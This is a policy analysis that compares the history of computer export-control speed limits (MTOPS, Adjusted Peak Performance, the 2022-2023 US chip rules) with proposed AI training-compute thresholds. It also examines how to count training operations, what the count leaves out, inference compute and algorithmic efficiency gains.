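Since the 1980s, governments have required companies to get a licence before selling computers faster than a stated speed to certain countries. These export limits resemble a training-compute threshold more closely than limits on tonnage or plutonium do, because they also used a measure of computation as a proxy for danger in a technology that improved every year.

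### From 100 million operations a second to 190 billion

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, a committee that coordinated restrictions on exports to communist countries. Until the mid-1980s the restrictions covered nearly every computer. Then factories around the world began making personal computers by the million, and nobody could keep them from crossing borders. In January 1985 the US Commerce Department lifted restrictions on models such as the IBM PC-XT. From then on, officials needed a way to distinguish dangerous computers from ordinary ones.

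*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study that the US government commissioned, describes how the United States and Japan set these limits. Under a 1984 accord, the two governments kept a list of the ten or so fastest models by name, and controlled new models that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second. In 1988 the US Commerce Department proposed a general limit of 160 million, the peak speed of the Cray-1, a supercomputer from the 1970s. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a formula that rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. For most machines, one MTOPS was roughly a million floating-point operations per second.

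| Announced or adopted | US limit | Note |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 100 million operations per second | Accord with Japan |
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | First formula |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS | Four tiers of countries from now on |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | For countries such as China and Russia |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Same countries |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Same countries |
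| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | Second formula |
| September 2016 | 12.5 weighted teraflops | Up from 8.0 |

The later figures come from GAO, Congress's audit office, and from notices by the Commerce Department's export bureau, such as *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (Bureau of Export Administration, 2000). GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions between 1993 and January 2002, which together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold, doubling it about every ten months. Five of the seven came in the thirty months from July 1999.

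Computer makers wanted the increases because their ordinary products kept exceeding the limit. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's workstations were now over it. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete. According to Goodman and colleagues, the government tended to put off each review until industry applied enough pressure.

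The increase to 190,000 MTOPS shows how weak the analysis behind a new limit could be. By law the President had to justify a new limit to Congress, and the justification listed ten companies expected to soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO contacted the companies and found that only Unisys was making one. Officials had taken the forecast from the computer industry. Demand was also small. In 2001 exporters applied for just 16 licences for machines at or above the old limit, and the department approved all but one.

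The President could change the number but not the unit, because a 1998 statute was written in MTOPS. By 2001 most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of exporting countries that succeeded CoCom, wanted to remove computers from their control list. The United States refused, partly because its own law required it to keep using MTOPS. Officials also forgot to update some limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) says that one section kept a figure of 500 MTOPS through several increases because officials "repeatedly overlooked" it. Another control, aimed at terrorism, still began at 6 MTOPS in 2006, about the speed of an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s.

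### Why the formula stopped working

The 1991 formula, Composite Theoretical Performance, rated a computer from its specifications. An exporter took the rate at which each processor could execute operations, adjusted it for the length of the numbers the processor handled, and combined the results for the whole machine. Nobody had to run a test program, so the rating did not depend on software. But two machines with the same rating could perform very differently in use, because the formula took little account of memory or of how quickly the processors exchanged data.

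A bigger problem was that the formula rated one machine at a time. A buyer could network many ordinary computers, each well under the limit, into a cluster. Goodman and colleagues observed that a cluster is "only as controllable as its most controllable component", and most clusters had no component that a government could control. In 1995 a cluster of about 16 workstations could match a supercomputer on many problems that split into independent parts. It did poorly at weather prediction, in which the processors must exchange data constantly.

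Officials still disagreed about clusters in 2002. Some in the Defense Department thought that commercial clustering had made every limit on single machines pointless, while the Defense Intelligence Agency thought that hostile countries still faced serious obstacles. The State Department agreed with the first group and pointed out that the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore were moving to clusters. GAO was less sure, because a home-made cluster is slower and takes a lot of labour.

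The count was also becoming less reliable. Makers of cheap processors had added instructions for sound and video that work on short numbers, and the formula counted these. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that this overstated a machine's scientific computing power by as much as a factor of two. According to the bureau's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), some ratings required proprietary design details, and even with those details experts had trouble agreeing on the answer.

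The United States and Japan proposed a replacement in 2005. All the Wassenaar members accepted it that December, and the United States put it into force in April 2006. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) is a weighted sum over the processors in a machine:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Here R is the number of operations a processor can perform per second, in trillions, counting only additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors, which were typical of traditional supercomputers, apply one instruction to a long row of numbers. At the first limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops, an exporter needed a licence for a vector machine above about 0.83 trillion operations per second, or for any other machine above 2.5 trillion.

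The new formula was simpler, but it excluded clusters. The bureau's guide uses the example of a processor that performs 5.2 billion operations per second, or 0.00156 weighted teraflops. A Cray XT3 with 4,096 such processors on Cray's own network rates 6.39, more than eight times the 2006 limit. If the buyer instead put 4,096 equally fast processors into four-processor servers connected by Ethernet, the rating would be only 0.00624, because the formula counted a single server no matter how many were connected. The Cray is better at problems that need constant communication, but not by as much as the thousandfold difference in ratings. The limit applied to the hardware governments could still control, which was special-purpose machines from a few makers.

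The restriction to 64-bit numbers stopped sound and video instructions from inflating ratings, but it later caused a different problem because developers now train AI models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A chip that can't handle 64-bit numbers is rated zero. An Nvidia A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second but at most 19.5 trillion 64-bit ones, so its rating in weighted teraflops leaves out most of what makes it useful for AI.

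### The gap between the uncontrollable and the dangerous

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace bargaining over the limit with a test that anyone could repeat. They started from three premises: some dangerous uses need powerful computers, some hostile countries can pursue those uses, and governments can control who gets the machines. If all three hold, there must be a range of performance levels within which a limit makes sense.

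The bottom of the range, U, is the power of the best computer that governments can't control. The top, D, is the lowest power above U that any dangerous use requires. A limit below U can't be enforced and burdens exporters for no benefit, while a limit above D lets through machines powerful enough for the dangerous use. If every dangerous use that matters requires less power than U, no limit is worth keeping.

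To estimate U, they considered the features that make a computer hard to track: small size, a low entry price, sales through dealers, easy upgrades, and the number already sold. Companies said tracking becomes difficult at somewhere between about 200 and several thousand units. As a rule of thumb, the study treated a mid-range machine as uncontrollable two years after its first shipment. To estimate D, they asked people who did military computing for the smallest machine they could manage with.

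For mid-1995 they put U at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found that one group of dangerous uses, in weapons research and development, started at about 7,000, and another, in military operations, at about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 therefore passed the test, but only briefly, because they expected U to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They wanted a review at least once a year.

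The researchers had only about three months and warned that their survey of applications was incomplete. The estimate of D also came from American practitioners with plenty of hardware. Scientists with poor computers may write more efficient programs, which would lower the true figure. Even for the same users, D tends to fall over time because better algorithms and software need less computing to get the same result. New and more demanding uses can still appear above it. The study found that most military applications were already below U, and that the computing needed to design a nuclear weapon that would explode was "no longer controllable".

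Georgia Tech's page for *Building on the Basics* describes the study as much of the basis for the policy that Clinton announced in October 1995. Later increases in the limit followed only half of the study's test. The government kept the limit above the level it believed it could not control, but stopped considering which military applications that would allow. Defense officials told GAO that the number was based on the market and what the administration believed it could control, not on military applications. By 2002, computers at or below the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 per cent of the Defense Department's own military computing needs. An Energy Department review in 2001 had concluded that 10,000 MTOPS would already be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers. The State Department fairly replied that most of these military applications would run on uncontrolled computers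 anyway, so a lower limit would not have prevented them.

The same test applies to training compute, though the numbers are much less certain. Here, U is the largest training run a developer could carry out without a government noticing. Suppose governments could lose track of 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each about three times as fast as an A100. Those chips would perform about 10^24 operations if they ran at 40 per cent of full speed for a year. With 1,000 chips, U would be about 10^25, the same as the European threshold.

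D is the least compute needed to train a model capable of catastrophic harm, and nobody knows what it is. If D were 10^26 and U were 10^24, the European threshold would fall in the middle of the range. MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 would be at the bottom, and California's threshold would be at the top, where a developer could train a dangerous model just under the line. If D were 10^24 or less, no threshold would pass the test unless governments became better at finding chips.

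They could become better at it, because U depends partly on how much effort they are willing to make. Goodman and colleagues acknowledged that what counts as uncontrollable depends on the cost people will accept, which varies with the risk they perceive. Export officials mostly had to rely on vendors and occasional visits. By early 2002 the United States had more than 700 outstanding checks on computers it had sold to China, where the government scheduled the visits. A treaty that required states to register every large group of chips might push U well below 10^24. MIRI's proposal to monitor training from 10^22 operations only makes sense with such a system.

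The range can also close from both ends. Suppose it runs from 10^24 to 10^26, a hundredfold gap. If unregistered chips double in speed every two years and better training methods halve D every year, the gap shrinks by a factor of about 2.8 a year and disappears in less than four and a half years. Faster chips alone would take 13 years to close it, and better methods alone would take between six and seven. In 1995 the gap was less than twofold, and the forecast was for it to close within about two years.

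This argument assumes that the threshold is meant to catch a fixed kind of danger. If it is meant only to pick out the most advanced models of the day, the regulator can raise it as the largest training runs grow, and the test matters mainly for judging whether the threshold can be enforced.

### Chips made to fit under the line

In October 2022 the United States returned to computing limits, this time for single chips and with China as the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted advanced chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making them. The main control applied to chips that reached both of two limits, which were in effect set to cover an existing chip, the A100. The first limit was 4,800 for processing performance, which the bureau calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second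 by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. The A100 scores 312 × 16, or 4,992. The second limit was on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, gives it as 600 gigabytes per second, which is also the A100's speed.

By the time of a public briefing six days after the rule appeared, the responsible official, Kendler (2022), had received more than 100 written questions. Nvidia soon responded to the rule by cutting the A100's connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second, leaving its arithmetic speed unchanged, and selling the chip in China as the A800. It did much the same with the faster H100, which became the H800. Slower connections make it harder to train a model across thousands of chips, but the chips remained very useful.

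The government responded a year later. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection limit, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough to bring a chip under control. It also added a measure of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to catch small, efficient chips that a buyer could use in large numbers. According to Export Compliance Daily, a lower category covered chips that scored from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and those that scored 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2. The bureau explained that chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The rule now used six numbers instead of two, and in April 2024 the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) corrected errors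 in the new text.

Nvidia then designed the H20, a large chip with much of its arithmetic capacity switched off. It scores 2,368, just under 2,400, and its large area keeps its performance density below 3.2. It also has fast memory, which neither measure covers and which matters a great deal for running trained models.

The US government has both tightened and loosened its controls since then. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule requiring licences worldwide, but in May the next administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and eased the restriction that summer. In January 2026 the bureau began reviewing, case by case, sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, which scores more than three times the 2022 limit.

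### How far the comparison holds

Export limits applied to the speed of a machine or chip, whereas a training threshold applies to the total number of operations in a run, so the threshold is sturdier in one respect. Faster hardware overtook each export limit within a few years, but a run of 10^25 operations is the same size on any chip. Clustering is also less of a loophole, because operations count toward the total whichever machine performs them, and linking 4,096 processors by Ethernet would not reduce that total a thousandfold.

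Hardware progress makes each operation cheaper, so more developers can afford to train models above a compute threshold, just as workstation makers came to sell what the law called supercomputers. If the 1990s are a guide, those developers will press for a higher threshold. Better algorithms create the opposite problem, because they lower D and let dangerous models fit under the threshold. Goodman and colleagues noticed this effect in weapons software, but hardware was improving so fast that it was a secondary concern. It is the main concern for a training threshold, and the export record offers little evidence about how governments would deal with it.

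The record is more relevant to how developers might design around a limit. The 2022 rule controlled only chips that exceeded both of its limits, so lowering either one was enough. Nvidia had a large market to keep, and it needed only months to turn a controlled chip into a permitted one, openly and legally. A developer under a training cap would have at least as strong a motive, but it would have to adjust different things. Reducing a secondary feature such as connection speed wouldn't get it under a limit on total operations.

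CoCom and Wassenaar were groups of supplier countries that restricted what outsiders could buy, and China belonged to neither. A government that joined a training treaty would limit its own developers as well as those of its rivals, and the rivals would have to agree to inspection. Inspection could make cheating easier to detect than it was with exported computers. Each party would also have a say in setting the limit, which China never had with the MTOPS limits.

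The frequent revisions show that governments can change a computing limit quickly, and even replace its unit, without a new treaty. Wassenaar, which decides by consensus, has revised its lists every year since 1996. But a limit that needs seven changes in eight years gives companies and inspectors little to plan around, and these changes did not keep it tied to the danger. The Montreal Protocol's parties also revised their limits often, but they followed regular scientific assessments of the harm, while American officials mostly followed the computer market.

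International agreement also came more slowly than national action. After the 2002 increase, the American limit was nearly seven times Wassenaar's, which stayed at 28,000 MTOPS. The Commerce Department objected that it had only widened an exemption and left the formal US limit unchanged, but GAO replied that the practical effect was the same. Agreed changes also took time to reach national law. Wassenaar members agreed on a higher APP limit in December 2009, but the President's report justifying it went to Congress only in February 2011, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The increase from 8.0 to 12.5 weighted teraflops was quicker. The American rule followed the agreement by nine months, according to the bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

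Every change to the MTOPS limit after 1991 was an increase. Exporters welcomed these increases, and no member country lost sales because of them. The United States acted alone in making the notable tightenings, in October 2022 and October 2023.

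## How training operations are counted, and what the count leaves out

Developers and inspectors have to calculate the number of training operations, because it can't be read off a finished model. They can calculate it from the model's design and the amount of text it trained on, or from the chips used for training. On large runs, the two results are usually within a factor of two of each other. Governments would find it harder to agree on which computing to count as part of a run.

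### Two ways to count one run

One calculation needs only the number of parameters in the model, N, and the number of tokens in its training text, D. A token is a word or part of a word. To predict the next token, a computer multiplies an incoming value by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The total is therefore

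C ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a useful example because few developers publish both the parameter count and the number of training tokens for a model this large. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times their product is 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same total that Meta reports.

The formula omits attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones, which takes more work as the text gets longer. As a fraction of the work the formula counts, attention is roughly the number of layers times the text length times the model's width, divided by N. Llama has 126 layers and represents each token with 16,384 numbers (its width), so attention adds about 4 per cent for texts of 8,000 tokens and 67 per cent for texts of 131,000. According to Erben and colleagues, only about 5 per cent of Llama's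 training used the longer texts, so attention adds about 7 per cent overall. Their own detailed calculation gives a total of 4.06 × 10^25 operations.

The other calculation starts from the hardware:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100 per cent because chips often wait for data or for one another. Meta's model card reports 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for the 405B model, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. Nvidia gives the chip's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format that Meta used. Glenn Lockwood's *Llama 3.1*, a page of technical notes, records that each chip achieved 380 to 430 trillion, or about 38 to 43 per cent of the peak. At 40 per cent utilisation, the training total is 4.4 × 10^25 operations.

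| Calculation for Llama 3.1 405B | Operations |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| The same, with attention added (Erben and colleagues) | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| NVIDIA's figure for one 8,192-token text, scaled up to all the training data | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at 40 per cent of peak speed | 4.4 × 10^25 |

The highest figure is 16 per cent above the lowest. The chip-hours amount to 78 days on the 16,384 chips Meta used, but 3.8 × 10^25 operations at that speed would take only 68 days. Erben and colleagues estimate that chip failures reduced utilisation by only about 1 per cent, so failures explain little of the difference. Attention, slower stages of the run and later training could account for the rest.

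When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, though the gap varied widely between models. They want developers to report both figures and regulators to use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures' product. The regulator could treat a large gap between the figures as a sign of a mistake or a missing part of the run. If a regulator had to choose one method, Erben and colleagues would prefer the hardware calculation, because it reveals less about the model's design and the company that supplied the chips can check it.

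The main uncertainty in the hardware calculation is utilisation, which an outsider has to estimate. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60 per cent, so someone who knew only Meta's chips and hours would put Llama between 2.2 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 operations. The European Commission (2025), whose guidelines for general-purpose models accept either method, also had to guess. In one worked example, it assumed 50 per cent utilisation for an unnamed model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips, and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

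Those details match Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. Its 6 × N × D total is about 7 × 10^22, roughly a tenth of the other method's result, so the model is below the Commission's threshold of 10^23 by one permitted method and above it by the other. Meta used the outputs of two larger models as training targets for this one. Running those models takes chip time that the formula doesn't count, which may explain part of the gap.

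### What counts as one operation

Computers store numbers in formats of different lengths and work faster on the shorter ones. An H100 chip performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its speed on 16-bit ones. The European Commission counts operations in every format equally. American export rules multiply a chip's speed by the length of the numbers, which gives the H100 almost the same score in both formats.

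A training threshold works better if it counts all operations equally than if it weights them by the length of the numbers. Erben and colleagues report that, for the same number of operations, training with 32-bit numbers produces only a marginally better model than training with 16-bit numbers. If a treaty weighted operations by length, a developer could halve its count by switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, with little loss in model quality. Under equal counting, the switch still saves time and money but doesn't lower the count. Inspectors who count from the hardware still need to know the format, because confusing 8 bits with 16 doubles or halves the result. For runs that mix formats, Erben and colleagues advise assuming the shortest, which errs towards a higher count.

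Very short number formats are more of a problem for the count. In BitNet, an experimental design, each parameter takes up a single bit and simple additions replace most of the multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could then fall as low as 0.16, but they derive that figure from the energy the operations use, not the number of operations. Removing every multiplication and keeping the additions would only halve the number of operations. The EU's threshold refers to "floating point operations", while California's also covers operations on integers, so a developer that trained a model in integer arithmetic could dispute whether the EU threshold applied.

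Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. For these models, N should include only the parameters that are active for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold. An inspector who knew only the model's full size would get 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and well above the threshold.

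Developers also discard some intermediate results to save memory and compute them again when needed, which can increase the work by as much as a third. The Commission leaves these repeated calculations out of its count. A chip's activity log includes them, so an inspector working from the log would have to subtract them.

Nearly all the operations in training are matrix multiplications, and the formula assumes the ordinary method, which takes about n^3 multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a faster one. He cut each matrix into quarters and showed that seven multiplications of these blocks are enough, instead of the usual eight. Repeating this on smaller blocks saves another eighth of the multiplications each time, but requires extra additions. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that takes about n^2.25 operations for very large matrices,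 and in November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

An exponent describes how fast the work grows as matrices get larger, but leaves out a constant factor. At n = 16,384, the width of Llama 3.1 405B, n^3 is about 1,450 times n^2.25, so the new method would save operations at that size only if its constant were less than about 1,450 times the ordinary method's. The earlier methods with the lowest exponents have such large constants that they save operations only on matrices too big for any computer to hold. The 9/4 result alone does not show whether the new method is any more practical. Even a method that needs fewer operations might not speed up training, because AI chips have circuits built for ordinary multiplication. Strassen's method works at practical sizes, but three rounds of it would save at most a third of the multiplications.

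Negotiators could avoid the problem by counting nominal operations, meaning the number that the ordinary method would need, whichever method the developer uses. The formula 6 × N × D already does this. But the Commission's guidelines describe the quantity as the number of operations performed, and Erben and colleagues recommend counting actual operations for unusual designs such as BitNet. Under either wording, a developer with a practical fast method could claim a lower total for the same model. With nominal counting, though, that developer's total would not match the chips' own records.

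### What belongs to the run

The AI Act sets its threshold for the "cumulative" computation used in training. The European Commission's guidelines say that, as a general rule, developers should include all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. They also list exceptions, which the Commission says may change as technology evolves. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. For general-purpose models without systemic risk, the Commission uses a second, narrower count that includes only computing that directly updates the parameters.

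Erben and colleagues also include computing by default but draw the boundary differently. Under their test, computing counts if it directly changes the parameters of the final model or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. To limit paperwork, they would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor components that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks for it.

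| Computing used for | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Included | Included |
| Generating private synthetic data | Included, even for discarded samples | Usually excluded |
| Generating public synthetic data | Excluded | Excluded |
| Training a larger "teacher" model | Excluded | Excluded, though running it may count |
| Training models that are later merged | Included | Included, but shared training only once |
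| Discarded experiments | Excluded | Excluded |

**Synthetic data** is text that an AI model writes and a developer then uses for training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. Suppose a model of the same size writes ten tokens for each one the developer keeps. Generation then takes 20 operations per parameter for every token kept, so counting it raises the total more than fourfold. The Commission requires developers to count these operations, but exempts publicly accessible data because nobody could reliably tell it from other public text. A developer could therefore remove generation from its count by publishing the data. Erben and colleagues would exclude the generation of all reusable synthetic data, partly because auditors would struggle to identify which model wrote it. They acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic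 data generation as part of training.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that succeeded, so generating data is harder to separate from training. Erben and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program from 2017, which learned by playing against itself. The search that produced each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only parameter updates would have missed more than 99 per cent of the operations. Erben and colleagues would include the search, because the moves were valuable mainly to the version of the program that produced them. The Commission's general rule would also include it, but excludes the training of separate models that score the attempts.

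Heim and Koessler prefer to count only pretraining compute. They note that scaling laws describe pretraining, that developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and that fine-tuning usually takes only about 1 per cent as much compute. The highest share they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was 14 per cent. Their position was reasonable in 2024, but Erben and colleagues report that post-training took about 20 per cent of the compute for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which they say they would not have expected a year earlier. A treaty that counted only pretraining would also encourage developers to shift compute to later stages of training.

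**Distillation** trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose Llama 3.1 405B generates a trillion tokens and a developer uses them to train a model with 8 billion parameters. Generating the text takes 8.1 × 10^23 operations, and training the small model takes 4.8 × 10^22. Even if both count, the total is about a fortieth or less of the operations Meta used to train the larger model. The small model will not match the larger one, but it benefits from the larger model's training, which its own count omits. Meta used the 405B model to improve its smaller Llama models.

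This exclusion does limited harm under a trigger because the teacher is itself above the threshold and subject to the law. It would be more serious under a cap. Developers could use models they trained before the treaty took effect to teach new models below the cap, and counting the operations in the new training runs would not show how much the new models had gained from their teachers.

**Merging** raises the opposite problem, because it can increase the operation count much faster than it increases capability. Suppose a developer builds one mixture-of-experts model from ten existing models that each took 10^25 operations. The Commission's guidelines count the training behind all the combined parameters, which gives 10^26. For this kind of combination, Erben and colleagues would count only the operations behind the largest model, which gives 10^25. They concede that a developer could exploit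 their rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they had seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

Discarded runs do not count under either approach, even if the developer's staff learned a great deal from them. Otherwise, a careful developer that ran many experiments would have a higher total than a careless one with an identical model. To apply this exclusion, an inspector must be able to establish that no parameters from a supposed experiment ended up in the final model.

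How **later modification** is counted depends on who does it. If the original developer continues to train a model, the Commission treats it as the same model and adds the new operations to the total, even after release. If another company modifies the model, that company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

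The Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more operations on a larger model. This makes the rule lenient for large models. A company could spend 1.2 × 10^25 operations modifying Llama 3.1 405B, more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and still use less than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Large changes in capability can also take less than a third. On the figures above, R1's post-training used about a quarter as much compute as its pretraining and greatly improved its reasoning. The Commission describes the rule as indicative and says its approach may change. A treaty would need a firmer rule that also covered a series of companies each adding a little less than the limit.

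### How exact a treaty's count has to be

Hooker's 2024 critique of compute thresholds had already raised several of these difficulties, including mixture-of-experts models and fine-tuning spread over a model's life. Heim and Koessler accept that there is no standard way to count and that the ambiguity could cause legal problems. They reply that the exact method is not critical while the largest runs grow fourfold a year. At that rate, a disagreement by a factor of 1.4 equals about three months of growth. Erben and colleagues note that thresholds operate on a scale of factors of ten, so even doubling the estimate for a run of 2 × 10^25 operations would not take it to the next threshold. But they warn that every definition will encourage developers to find training methods that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose.

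Both sides have a point, because they are mostly describing different kinds of error. Measurement errors run to tens of per cent, or at worst a factor of about two when the records are good. Differences over what to include can change the total fourfold, as with synthetic data, or several hundredfold, as with AlphaGo Zero. Better instruments cannot settle disputes over what to include, so negotiators have to agree on definitions and keep them up to date.

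The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, reported to two significant figures. This is adequate for a notification threshold, since a developer near the threshold can notify anyway. Under a cap, however, developers would plan runs to finish just below the limit. If MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 operations came with the Commission's margin, a run reported at 0.9 × 10^24 could have used 1.17 × 10^24 without the developer breaking the counting rule. A cap would need either a narrower margin or a rule that the upper end of the estimate must be below the limit.

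A 30 per cent margin is still much smaller than the factor of two that American officials claimed for their estimates of Soviet nuclear tests. The source of the error also differs, because a developer has records of its own chips, parameters and tokens, so nobody has to infer the total from afar. Two governments with the same records and definitions should reach nearly the same total, though whether a government would hand over those records is a question of inspection.

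Warheads come in whole numbers, so a treaty that limits them cannot allow a margin of 30 per cent. For training compute, the formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of model parameters and D is the number of training tokens, could work much like START's agreed number of warheads for each type of missile. Both sides can calculate the same figure, even if the chips performed a slightly different number of operations.

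The naval treaties' "standard displacement", which left out fuel, more closely resembles the Commission's exclusions. That exclusion could stay fixed because ships still needed fuel, but training methods change within a year, so a compute treaty would need a way to amend its counting rule as well as its limit. The Montreal Protocol's parties can make a similar change by adjusting the ozone-depleting potential assigned to each chemical.

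Even with these defects, training compute is better defined than the main alternatives. A model's score on a capability test depends on which questions the testers choose, what instructions they give the model and which tools they let it use. Two governments that disagreed about a compute figure could repeat the calculation line by line and find where they differ.

### Capability added after training

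A training threshold does not count inference compute, the operations used to run a model after training. Developers can use more of it to improve a model's answers, by having the model reason for longer before replying or produce many answers from which another program picks the best. A model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to generate a token and about 6N to train on one. Running the model has therefore used about as many operations as training it once it has generated three tokens for every token of training data, or about 47 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B.

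Using more inference compute can greatly improve a model's performance. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of visual puzzles, reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 76 per cent at one level of inference compute and 88 per cent with 172 times as much. Its training compute was the same in both cases. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that various enhancements after pretraining, some of which use more inference compute, can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

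Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, calls inference the clearest loophole in the existing thresholds. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to get a highly capable model while staying below a compute threshold. Three still involve some training: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an existing model. The fourth, using more inference compute, requires no further training. Ansari suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that samples and reasons at length. This hundredfold saving is illustrative, and the true figure will vary by task.

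The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that a shift from larger training runs to more inference would undermine rules based on training compute. Ord distinguished between inference while customers use a model and inference inside the developer's own training process. When customers use a model, extra inference adds to the cost of every answer, so the most capable systems may at first be too expensive for wide use. Inference during training can improve the model permanently. The model reasons at length about hard problems, the developer trains it to reach the same answers more quickly, and the improved model then starts on harder ones.

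Under the Commission's rules, operations that generate private training data count toward a model's training total, but operations that answer a customer do not. If a developer later trains on its customers' old conversations, the rules appear to add the operations that produced those conversations to the total. A model could then cross a threshold partly because of computing that its developer had originally sold as a service.

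Training compute still matters when developers use more inference. Erben and colleagues conclude that extensive pretraining still seems to be a necessary foundation, and that very small models lack the flexible reasoning of larger ones even when they do well on particular tests. A cap on training would therefore still hold developers back, but less so if they could run more inference. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found none that was adequate against a technically capable state. A government with large data centres could keep every training run below the cap and use more inference to recover some of the lost capability, without breaking the treaty.

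## How better algorithms change what a fixed number means

A training run of 10^25 operations produces a far better model in 2026 than it did in 2023, because researchers have found better designs, cleaner data and more effective ways to train a model after pretraining. Even if two governments counted the operations in every run accurately and agreed on the totals, a fixed limit in their treaty would still allow more capable models each year.

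### The arithmetic of effective compute

Researchers express this improvement in units of compute. If this year's methods reach a given performance with a third of the operations that last year's methods needed, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. A run's effective compute is the number of operations a developer would have needed for the same result with the methods of some base year:

effective compute = C × g^t

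Here C is the actual training compute, g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, and t is the number of years since the base year. At g = 3, a run of 10^24 operations two years after the base year has an effective compute of 9 × 10^24 operations.

A cap fixes C, so the effective compute it allows grows by a factor of g every year. Equivalently, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today will take 10^25 ÷ g^t after t years. After three years, that is about 3.7 × 10^23 operations if g = 3, or 10^22 if g = 10, which is roughly what one A100 chip can perform in a year at full speed.

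| Yearly gain g | Operations needed in three years for what takes 10^25 today | Time until a fixed cap allows what once took 10 times as much | Time until it allows what once took 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 10^22 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 7 months | 13 to 14 months |

Suppose MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations is in force and a model trained with today's methods becomes dangerous at 10^26. The hundredfold margin would last about four years at g = 3 and little more than one year at g = 60. A treaty meant to run for ten years without revision would need a margin of 3^10, or about 59,000, even at the slowest of these rates. The cap would then have to be 1.7 × 10^21 operations, which a single A100 could perform in about two months.

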